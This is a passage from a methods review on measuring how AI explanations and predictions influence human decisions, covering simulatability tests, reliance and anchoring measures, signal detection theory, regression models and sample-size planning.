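Several studies from 2026 apply these ideas to explanations that language models write about their own answers. Hong and Roth's study is the most relevant because it included 28 human participants. The participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. In a second phase, they guessed again while also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

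| Kind of follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "Some", "most" or "all" changed | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement. Each row covers 100 questions, so if the guesses were independent, the 95% interval for the overall difference would run from about −3 to 7 points. People's confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. As in the staged reveal by Cohen and colleagues, confidence rose without a detectable gain in accuracy, and looking at the question a second time may explain some of the increase.

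People's written reasons suggest when explanations help. People predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition the explanation didn't mention, they had no basis for a prediction. Some people abandoned a correct first guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger benefits, but with language models as the guessers. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features. Five other models guessed a model's answer to the second case after seeing its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured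 the gain as a share of the possible improvement, using the formula that Gajos and Mamykina used when people's accuracy rose. Depending on the model, explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, or 4 to 11 percentage points.

To check whether any sensible reasoning about the case would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

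| Model being predicted | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than another model's in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But another model's explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on such knowledge.

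After reading the explanation, all five guessers were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases across the ten models reported. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model made the car swerve.

### Attributions, rationales and internal activity

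The kind of explanation also makes a large difference, at least when a language model is making the predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared three small models' own rationales with attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. They turned the attributions into sentences so that both were in ordinary language. GPT-5-mini then guessed how the small models would answer a second question about the same passage.

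| Explanation of the first answer | Change in exact matches, in points |
|---|---|
| Most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Influential text, reworded fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Fluent wording added little by itself, and isolated words didn't help. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but again much of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted. When GPT-5-mini was given a Llama model's reasoning, its exact matches rose by 24.0 points for predictions of that model and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions of the other two models.

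Some of this may be leakage, even though the explained question and the test question were different. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage didn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the test question was when that office was founded. Two questions about one passage can be so similar that reasoning about the first reveals the answer to the second. The guessing check can detect this if people guess the answer to the second question instead of the first.

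Explanations could also come from a model's internal activity instead of its own account. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that describe this activity in words. The researchers first looked for odd behaviour in real use. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Another language model then saw the original exchange and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour.

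None of the tools improved these judgements over reading the exchange alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that the feature caused the behaviour. A predictor needs that information to judge the effect of an edit, so an accurate description can still be no help in a counterfactual test.

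### Using language models in place of participants

Language models are cheaper to use as simulators than people, and there is some evidence that they can replace them. On factual yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human simulators (Cohen's kappa of 0.49) nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.50).

Hong and Roth's user study is less encouraging. On questions with two possible answers, the language model's guesses matched people's only about 60% of the time. Across all the explanations, the average gain was about 30 points for a weaker model, 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for people.

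These gains aren't strictly comparable, since people saw only some of the questions and only GPT-4's explanations. People also had to guess every time, while the models could leave questions unanswered. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions, which suggests that unanswered questions counted as errors. If so, explanations may have raised its score partly by making it answer more often.

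Language models used to predict another model's outputs can also be less sensitive to explanations than the test requires. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examined language models that simulated a classifier by predicting how it would label texts, such as the profession described in a biography. The classifier was right on half the test cases and wrong on the other half, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. Yet simulators that were given only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Balancing the test cases by correctness therefore isn't enough when the simulator tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

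Adding explanations changed few of the simulators' answers. In one comparison, an explanation method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both led to the same average score of 71.2%. The researchers suggest that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves rather than using the explanations. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most clearly on texts with easily confused emotions, where the simulators' own judgement was less useful.

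These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may use explanations better. But stronger models may also guess the classifier's output better without explanations, which would leave less room for explanations to help. The researchers recommend including more of the classifier's errors, choosing tasks that simulators can't easily solve, and comparing several simulators.

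Researchers who want to know whether explanations help people should also compare how much explanations improve people's guesses and the language model's guesses on the same cases. High agreement between the guesses isn't enough, because people and the language model may agree on the easy cases but respond differently to the explanations.

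## Measuring anchoring and reliance

Researchers have to turn the answers people give in these experiments into a measure of influence. The same data can show a lot of over-reliance on one measure and little on another. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on which measures to use. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 8 how often people agreed with the AI, and 8 how often they changed their answers.

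### Agreement and switching

Agreement with the model measures influence only when researchers compare it with agreement in a blind condition, where people don't see the predictions. Even then, the higher agreement is in the blind condition, the less it can increase. Suppose showing predictions raises agreement from 50% to 70% in one study and from 90% to 94% in another. The first increase is five times as large in percentage points, but disagreement fell by 40% in both studies.

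The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance this way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, as the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that it differs from the person's own. Other studies divide the number of switches by all decisions. If someone disagrees with the model on 40 of 200 cases and switches on 20 of those 40, the rate is 50% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

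A switch rate alone can't show whether people switch too often, because that depends on whether the person or the model is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose a model labels 80% of sentences correctly, there are two possible labels, and people's errors are unrelated to the model's. If a person is right 95% of the time, the model is right in only 17% of their disagreements. If the person is right 60% of the time, the model is right in 73% of them. A switch rate of 40% is therefore too high for the first person and probably too low for the second.

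### Accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong

To find out whether people follow the right predictions, researchers have to measure reliance on the model's correct answers separately from reliance on its errors. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which radiologists moved towards an AI's assessments but did not become more accurate on average, because they became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

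Researchers count over-reliance in different ways. Suppose that a model mislabels 100 sentences, and annotators label each one before and after seeing the prediction:

| First answer | Sentences | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong | 40 | 4 | 36 |

The over-reliance rate is 51% if every wrong final answer counts, but 36 of those answers were already wrong before the annotators saw the prediction. If only the right answers that annotators gave up count, the rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Accuracy falls 11 points, from 60% to 49%. A study with separate blind and assisted groups could estimate the 51% and the 11 points, but not the 25%, which requires each annotator's first answer.

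Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used the broad way of counting and another ten used a narrower pair of measures. The first, relative self-reliance, is the share of right first answers that people keep when the prediction is wrong, which is 75% in the example. The second, relative AI reliance, is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the prediction is right. Both measures leave out cases where the first answer already matched the prediction, so they miss the possible harm of a wrong prediction reassuring people who have made the same mistake.

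Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. The 80% figure alone overstates how well people used the AI, because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. People ended up with the right answer in about 52% of them and would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer.

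### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 30, sees a prediction of 60 and settles on 45, the weight of advice is 15/30, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. Someone who moves from 58 to 62 after seeing a prediction of 60 gets a weight of 2, although they moved by only four points. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, but this hides the people who moved away from the advice or went past it.

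Rosbach and colleagues describe a version that stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. In the first example, it also gives 15 / (15 + 15) = 0.5. But it ignores direction. Someone who moves from 30 to 15 after seeing 60 gets 15 / (15 + 45) = 0.25, which looks like a modest move towards the advice. Someone whose first estimate matched the advice gets 0.5 for any change.

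When people receive two pieces of advice, measuring their reliance requires a separate weight for each. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) estimated these weights by regression in a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, their own first forecast received about a third of the weight.

An average weight can hide very different behaviour. If people adopt the advice completely in half of the cases and ignore it in the other half, the average is 0.5, the same as if they always met it halfway. The right weight also depends on accuracy. For unbiased estimates with independent errors, the average error is smallest when

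ideal weight = (variance of the person's errors) / (variance of the person's errors + variance of the advice's errors)

If the person and the model are equally accurate, the ideal weight on the model's prediction is 0.5. If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model's have one of 10, the ideal weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, so a weight of 0.5 is higher than usual but still too low if the model is more accurate than the person.

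### Two measures in one pathology study

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring separately in 28 pathology experts, who judged the same 20 images first alone and later with an AI's help. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimate appeared together with explanations, including similar examples and markings on the detected cells, so neither measure isolates the effect of the prediction.

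To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. The automation bias rate is therefore 38 out of 560, or 7%.

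That denominator includes many cases in which automation bias was impossible, because the expert's first answer was wrong or the AI was right. If the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in 140 of the 560 cases, for example, experts would have switched to the AI's wrong answer in 27% of those 140 cases. The measure also excludes large changes that don't cross the threshold, such as a move from 90% to 40%, though it may count a move from 26% to 24%.

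To measure anchoring, the researchers predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Weight of advice, in the version that ignores direction, averaged 0.51. The AI therefore seems to have strongly influenced the experts' final estimates, although it rarely turned a correct classification into a wrong one.

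The effect of time pressure also depended on the measure. The automation bias rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280, but the weight on the AI's estimate was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Rosbach and colleagues report that automation bias was more severe under time pressure, because the average error in the automation bias cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

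Some of the weight on the AI's estimate would probably have appeared even if the experts had never seen it. An expert's second estimate would differ from the first anyway, and both the expert and the AI were estimating the same true percentage. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across images, and every estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Predicting a second unaided estimate from the first and the AI's hidden estimate would then give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.42. Real experts repeat some of their own errors, which would lower this figure, but the study can't show by how much. A group that made both rounds of estimates without help would provide the missing baseline for both measures.

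### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of cases apart from how readily they say yes. An annotator who judges whether sentences are accurate has some amount of evidence for each sentence, and she answers "accurate" if it exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of accurate sentences that she calls accurate. The false alarm rate F is the share of inaccurate sentences that she calls accurate. Her sensitivity, d′, and criterion, c, are

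d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is about 2 and c is 0. If she becomes more willing to answer "accurate", she might have 93% hits and 31% false alarms. Her d′ is still about 2, but c falls to about −0.5. A negative c means she answers "accurate" on weaker evidence, and a positive c means she requires stronger evidence.

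d′ has no finite value when either rate is 0% or 100%, because Z is infinite for both. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, handles such rates by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. Someone with 5 hits out of 5 then has a rate of 5.5/6, or 92%. The correction has a large effect when there are so few cases. A perfect score on 5 accurate and 5 inaccurate sentences gives a d′ of 2.8, while a perfect score on 50 of each gives 4.7.

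### A lower criterion with the same accuracy

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, by Benk and Miller, shows that these measures can reveal a difference that accuracy misses. Its 290 participants looked for themes in sets of 16 words, with ten cases for training and ten for testing. The AI's recommendations came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ detectably between the five conditions, but the criterion did. The table compares each group that had help with the group that had none.

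| Help from the AI | Difference in criterion | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | .002 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | < .001 |
| Recommendation and exploration of alternatives | −0.21 | < .001 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 | .137 |

People in all three groups that saw a recommendation accepted weaker evidence that a theme was present. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias, while exploration without a recommendation leaves people's standards of evidence about the same as without AI.

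Their tests support the first part of this better than the second. They compared each AI group with the group that had no AI, but didn't compare the AI groups that got a recommendation with those that didn't. One result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. All four estimates have a standard error of 0.06, and the differences between them have the same standard error if the groups were about the same size. The cleanest comparison is between people who explored alternatives with a recommendation and people who explored them without one. Their criteria differed by 0.12, which gives a p-value of about .05. The difference between a recommendation alone and exploration alone is 0.10, with a p-value of about .10. So there is only modest evidence that recommendations lower the criterion more than exploration does.

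Adding the explanation to a recommendation lowered the criterion by another 0.15 (p ≈ .01 by the same rough calculation), which is the effect of the explanation given the prediction. This suggests that an explanation can make people more inclined to say yes without helping them tell the two kinds of cases apart.

The lower criterion may not be a bias. The baseline criterion in Benk and Miller's statistical model was 1.16, so people without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present. If themes were present in half of the cases and both kinds of error were equally bad, the ideal criterion without help would be 0, and the recommendations moved people closer to it. But Benk and Miller have forensic work in mind, where a false accusation may be worse than a missed suspect. A lower criterion would then be more worrying.

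### Measuring the criterion after each prediction

A single criterion for each condition can also hide anchoring completely. If a prediction of "yes" makes people more willing to say yes and a prediction of "no" makes them less willing, the two shifts can cancel out. Researchers therefore have to calculate the criterion separately for "yes" and "no" predictions.

Suppose annotators judge equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate sentences. Without help, they have a d′ of 1.28 and a criterion of 0, so they are right 74% of the time. They then see predictions that are right 70% of the time on each kind of sentence.

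| Prediction | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" | .90 | .50 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| "Inaccurate" | .50 | .10 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| All cases together | .78 | .22 | 1.54 | 0 |

The last row shows no change in the criterion, although the prediction moved it by 1.28 in total. It shows an increase in sensitivity because the annotators' answers now include information from the model. Only the separate rows show that the annotators had changed how much evidence they required and were no better at reading the sentences themselves.

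Benk and Miller report one criterion for each condition, so the shift they found is the net shift after any opposing effects of "yes" and "no" recommendations cancelled out. GPT-4 may have recommended "yes" more often than "no", or people may have responded more strongly to "yes". In either case, the effect of individual recommendations could have been much larger than 0.19.

### How far the criterion should move

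The annotators in the example moved a long way towards the predictions, but this alone doesn't make it anchoring in the strict sense. After a prediction of "accurate", the sentence is more likely to be accurate, so a sensible annotator should demand less further evidence. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, compared people who had a diagnostic aid with an ideal user of the same aid. Their *Online Supplement 1* gives the ideal criterion when both kinds of error are equally costly:

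ideal c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the probability that the right answer is "yes" given what the model predicted, and d′ is the person's sensitivity without help. In the example, p is 0.7 when the model predicts "accurate" and 0.3 when it predicts "inaccurate". The ideal criteria are therefore ln(0.3/0.7) / 1.28 = −0.66 and ln(0.7/0.3) / 1.28 = +0.66. The annotators' criteria were −0.64 and +0.64, so the annotators shifted their criteria almost exactly as far as they should have. Their accuracy rose from 74% to 78%.

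Yet the usual measure would show serious over-reliance. On sentences that the model got wrong, the annotators' accuracy fell from 74% to 50%. On sentences that it got right, which were more than twice as common, their accuracy rose from 74% to 90%. Someone who can't tell in advance which predictions are wrong has to accept some extra errors to benefit from the right ones. Lower accuracy on the model's errors is good evidence that the model influenced people, but it doesn't show that they gave it too much weight.

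The ideal shift depends strongly on the model's accuracy. With the same d′, it is 0.32 in either direction for a model that is right 60% of the time and 1.71 for one that is right 90%. These values assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the annotator's evidence. If the same features of a sentence tend to mislead both the model and the annotator, the prediction adds less information and the criterion should move less.

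In the formula of Rastogi and colleagues, β is the weight a person gives the model and α is the weight they give their own evidence. If the person considers both answers equally likely beforehand, β/α equals the observed shift divided by the ideal shift. In the example, this ratio is 0.64/0.66, or about 0.97. A ratio of 2 could mean that someone gives the model twice its proper weight or that they give their own evidence half its proper weight. Someone with that ratio would be right 76% of the time, which is worse than the ideal 78% but better than working without the model.

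The criterion can also be misleading if people don't shift it at all. Suppose an annotator copies the prediction in a random 45% of cases and ignores it in the rest. After a prediction of "accurate", she has 86% hits and 59% false alarms, so c is −0.65, nearly the ideal value. But her d′ has fallen from 1.28 to 0.83, and she is right only 72% of the time, less often than without help. A lower d′ after each prediction than in the blind condition is therefore a sign that people are copying some predictions.

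In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) had people classify readings as signal or noise with an aid's help. They compared three statistical models of how people used the aid. In the first, people shift their criterion towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. In the second, they copy the aid on some trials. The third, a mixture of the two, fitted the data best, so people seem to do both.

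Experiments of this kind mostly find that people use good aids too little. The 127 participants in *Leaving money on the table* always fell short of the ideal, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's performance, but people came closest to the ideal with the worst aid because they rightly gave it little weight. These results show that an aid can influence people without influencing them too much. They may not carry over to ordinary labelling, because the tasks used simple displays instead of text or medical images.

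### Treating the advice as the signal

Signal detection theory can also describe the decision to follow the model, with a correct prediction as the signal. A hit is following the model when it is right, and a false alarm is following it when it is wrong. Then d′ measures how well people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and c measures their general reluctance to follow the model.

Berger and colleagues analysed their ten datasets this way. The overall averages, 34% hits and 20% false alarms, give a d′ of 0.43 and a criterion of +0.63, so people could barely tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to take it. Since the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, the ideal criterion for someone with that d′ would be about −1.1. However, the averages combine very different tasks, including Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people. In 16 further conditions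 with explanations, Berger and colleagues found no consistent change in either measure.

The same calculation clarifies the house-price experiment of Le and colleagues, which also appears in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024). Treating agreement with the model as following it gives these approximate values:

| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | d′ | c |
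|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.27 | −0.78 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 59% | 54% | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 76% | 53% | 0.63 | −0.39 |

Hiding the prediction raised the criterion, meaning that people agreed with the model less readily, but it did not make them better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Giving people evidence on all three prices more than doubled d′, which measures that ability.

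### Too much reliance or reliance in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues use this distinction to measure how much accuracy is lost to each problem. They developed the measure partly because the usual definitions can contradict each other. People with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But the same studies often find that most errors come from accepting the AI's mistakes, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

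In this invented example, an annotator and a model disagree on 100 sentences with two possible labels:

| Topic | Disagreements | Model right | Annotator follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| Familiar | 40 | 12 | 30 |

If the annotator chooses at random when to follow the model within each topic, she will get 58 answers right. An ideal decision-maker who knew only these rates would follow the model on every unfamiliar topic and never on a familiar one, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right answers. The annotator follows the model 80 times, while the ideal decision-maker would follow it 60 times, so by this definition she over-relies on it.

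To measure the effect of following the model too often, the framework compares the annotator with an ideal decision-maker who also has to follow the model 80 times. The ideal decision-maker would follow it on all 60 sentences on unfamiliar topics and 20 on familiar ones, and get 68 right. The drop from 76 to 68 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often. The drop from 68 to 58 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two sources could add. Always following the model would give 60 right answers, so that maximum is 16, and the losses are 0.50 and 0.63. Telling the annotator to follow the model less often would not help if she then followed it on 60 randomly chosen sentences, because she would still be choosing the wrong ones.

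Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment with LSAT questions by Bansal and colleagues, who had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's answers on. So an explanation that only made people more sceptical would not have helped much.

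In Lai and Tan's experiment, always following the model would have done almost as well as the ideal combination of human and model judgements, so people's own judgement could add little. The study can still show whether labels and heatmaps influence people, but it is a poor test of whether people and the model can do better together than either alone.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed the ideal decision-maker had already learned the right answer for every text from the data. No real person could do this, so part of the measured loss may be unavoidable. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar texts.

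Guo and colleagues later extended the approach to explanations, with three quantities that researchers can compare:

- **The theoretic value** is how much an ideal decision-maker gains from all the information in the case, compared with knowing only how common each answer is.
- **The human-complementary value** is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture.
- **The behavioural value** is how much the explanation actually improves people's decisions, which for accuracy is the difference between the combined and prediction-only conditions.

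A small behavioural value can mean that people used an explanation badly, or that the explanation could add little. In Lai and Tan's data, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In a second experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of those explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's decisions already reflected.

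*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a related measure to design explanations, valuing information for what it reveals about the right answer, not just about the AI's prediction. Researchers can also use these quantities before an experiment to choose explanations. Guo and colleagues recommend first collecting decisions from a small group without explanations, then picking the explanations that would add the most to what those people already know.

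## Analysing the data and choosing the sample size

The simplest way to analyse a four-group study is to calculate each person's accuracy and compare the group averages. A mixed-effects logistic model uses every answer separately, so it can allow for differences between people and between cases. If each person works in one condition and the same cases appear in all four, a suitable model is

log-odds of a right answer = b0 + b1·P + b2·E + b3·P·E + M·(b4 + b5·P + b6·E + b7·P·E) + person + case

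Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 for an accuracy of 50% and 0.85 for 70%. P is 1 if the person sees the prediction, and E is 1 if the person sees the explanation. M is 1 if the model is right about the case, whether or not the person sees its prediction. Otherwise, each is 0.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b0 | Log-odds of a right answer in the blind condition, on cases the model gets wrong |
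| b1 | Effect of the prediction alone on those cases, which is negative if wrong predictions mislead people |
| b2 | Effect of the explanation alone on those cases |
| b3 | Interaction of prediction and explanation on those cases |
| b4 | How much easier people in the blind condition find the cases the model gets right |
| b5, b6, b7 | How much b1, b2 and b3 change when the model is right |
| person | How far this person is above or below average |
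| case | How much easier or harder this case is than similar ones |

The person and case terms are random effects. The model treats each person's effect as a draw from a normal distribution and estimates how widely these effects vary, rather than estimating a separate coefficient for each person. It does the same for cases.

In a regression with 0/1 variables and interactions, a variable's own coefficient is its effect when the other variable is 0, as Gelman points out in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Here, b2 is the effect of the explanation when no prediction is shown and the model is wrong, though it is easy to misread as the effect in all cases. A team that already displays predictions needs b2 + b3 for cases the model gets wrong, and b2 + b3 + b6 + b7 for cases it gets right.

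Leaving out b5, b6 and b7 would force right and wrong predictions to have the same effect. The estimated effects differed in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), where people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent with no help, with a model's label, or with the label and the features the model had detected, such as time pressure. On emails the model got right, seeing the label multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. On emails the model got wrong, seeing the label multiplied the odds by about 0.6, though this drop wasn't statistically significant.

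Adding the features barely changed overall accuracy (81% without them, 83% with them). But on cases the model got wrong, accuracy was 55% with the label alone and 68% with the features (p = .047). The evidence for this benefit is weak, because a second study with photographs of sparrows found no significant difference of this kind.

Researchers should also convert the results from log-odds back into percentage points. Simonsohn (2017) warns in *Interactions in Logit Regressions* that an interaction can have one sign in log-odds and the opposite sign in the outcome. Suppose accuracy is 50% in the blind condition, 62% with the explanation, 80% with the prediction and 88% with both. The explanation adds 12 points on its own and 8 points when the prediction is also shown, so the interaction is −4 percentage points but +0.12 in log-odds.

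### Many answers from few people

Suppose each group has 20 people who judge 50 cases each and are right 70% of the time on average. If all 1,000 answers in a group were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would be about ±4.0 points. But if people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the interval is ±7.4 points. Fifty answers from one careful annotator give a good estimate of her accuracy but much less information about the display, because another annotator might have done worse with the same display. Researchers who treat answers from the same person as independent will often mistake a difference between people for an effect of the explanation.

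Treating answers as independent also makes intervals too narrow with real data. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 693 people judge whether texts came from a person or an AI, with explanations from one of four differently trained models. Their analysis, which included random effects for people and texts, estimated accuracy with the best explanations at 63.7%, with an interval of about 3.2 points on either side. If the people who saw those explanations gave a quarter of the 7,455 answers, treating their answers as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 2.2 points on either side.

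A random effect for each case allows some cases to be harder than others, but it treats the effect of an explanation as the same for all of them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a more flexible model in which the effect of the experimental condition can also vary between images. This matters when generalising to new cases. If an explanation's effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average effect in a study with 20 cases is at least 15/√20, or 3.4 points, however many people take part.

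### How many people a study needs

With n people per group and a standard deviation of 12 points between people, the standard errors are

difference between two groups: 12 × √(2/n)

interaction: 12 × √(4/n)

The interaction has a larger standard error because it combines four uncertain averages instead of two. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% intervals:

| People per group | Difference between two groups | Interaction |
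|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±7.4 points | ±10.5 points |
| 50 | ±4.7 points | ±6.7 points |
| 91 | ±3.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| 181 | ±2.5 points | ±3.5 points |

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 ensures that 80% of estimates get that far. To detect a 5-point effect of the explanation given the prediction, researchers therefore need

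5 = 2.8 × 12 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.8 × 12 / 5)² ≈ 91 people per group

For a 5-point interaction, the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so n is about 181 per group, or 724 people across the four groups. A study that measures only the effect of adding an explanation when everyone sees the prediction needs two groups and 182 people in total.

If the explanation alone adds 5 points, a 5-point interaction is also large, because it means the explanation adds nothing once people see the prediction. If the explanation adds 5 points alone and 2.5 given the prediction, the interaction is only 2.5 points and n rises to about 723 per group. Gelman shows that a study large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. In such a study, estimates of the interaction that reach significance are on average more than three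 times too large.

Asking each person to judge more cases reduces the required sample size only modestly. In the example with 50 cases per person, the standard deviation of 12 points combines about 6.5 points from chance and about 10 from real differences between people (their squares add). Doubling the number of cases lowers the standard deviation to about 11 points and n from 91 to 78. It may be better to have everyone judge a separate set of cases before seeing any of the model's output. If accuracy on these cases has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy in the main task, adjusting for it reduces n from 91 to about 58.

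Measuring over-reliance takes more people, because it depends on the few cases that the model gets wrong. If each person sees ten such cases and people get 60% of them right, detecting a 5-point effect requires about 215 people per group.

Many studies start from a conventional effect size instead. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested conversational guidance for reading AI explanations, assumed a "medium" effect and arrived at 53 people per condition. With a standard deviation of 12 points, a comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.5 points, about six times the average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis.

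Simulation is more reliable than a standard formula. Researchers generate many artificial datasets that contain the effect they care about, analyse each with the planned statistical model, and count how often they detect the effect. Bogani and colleagues did this for a small three-way interaction and chose 85 people per group. Simulation can account for the number of cases and the predictive model's error rate, but the result still depends on the assumed effect and variation.

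### Showing that an explanation adds little

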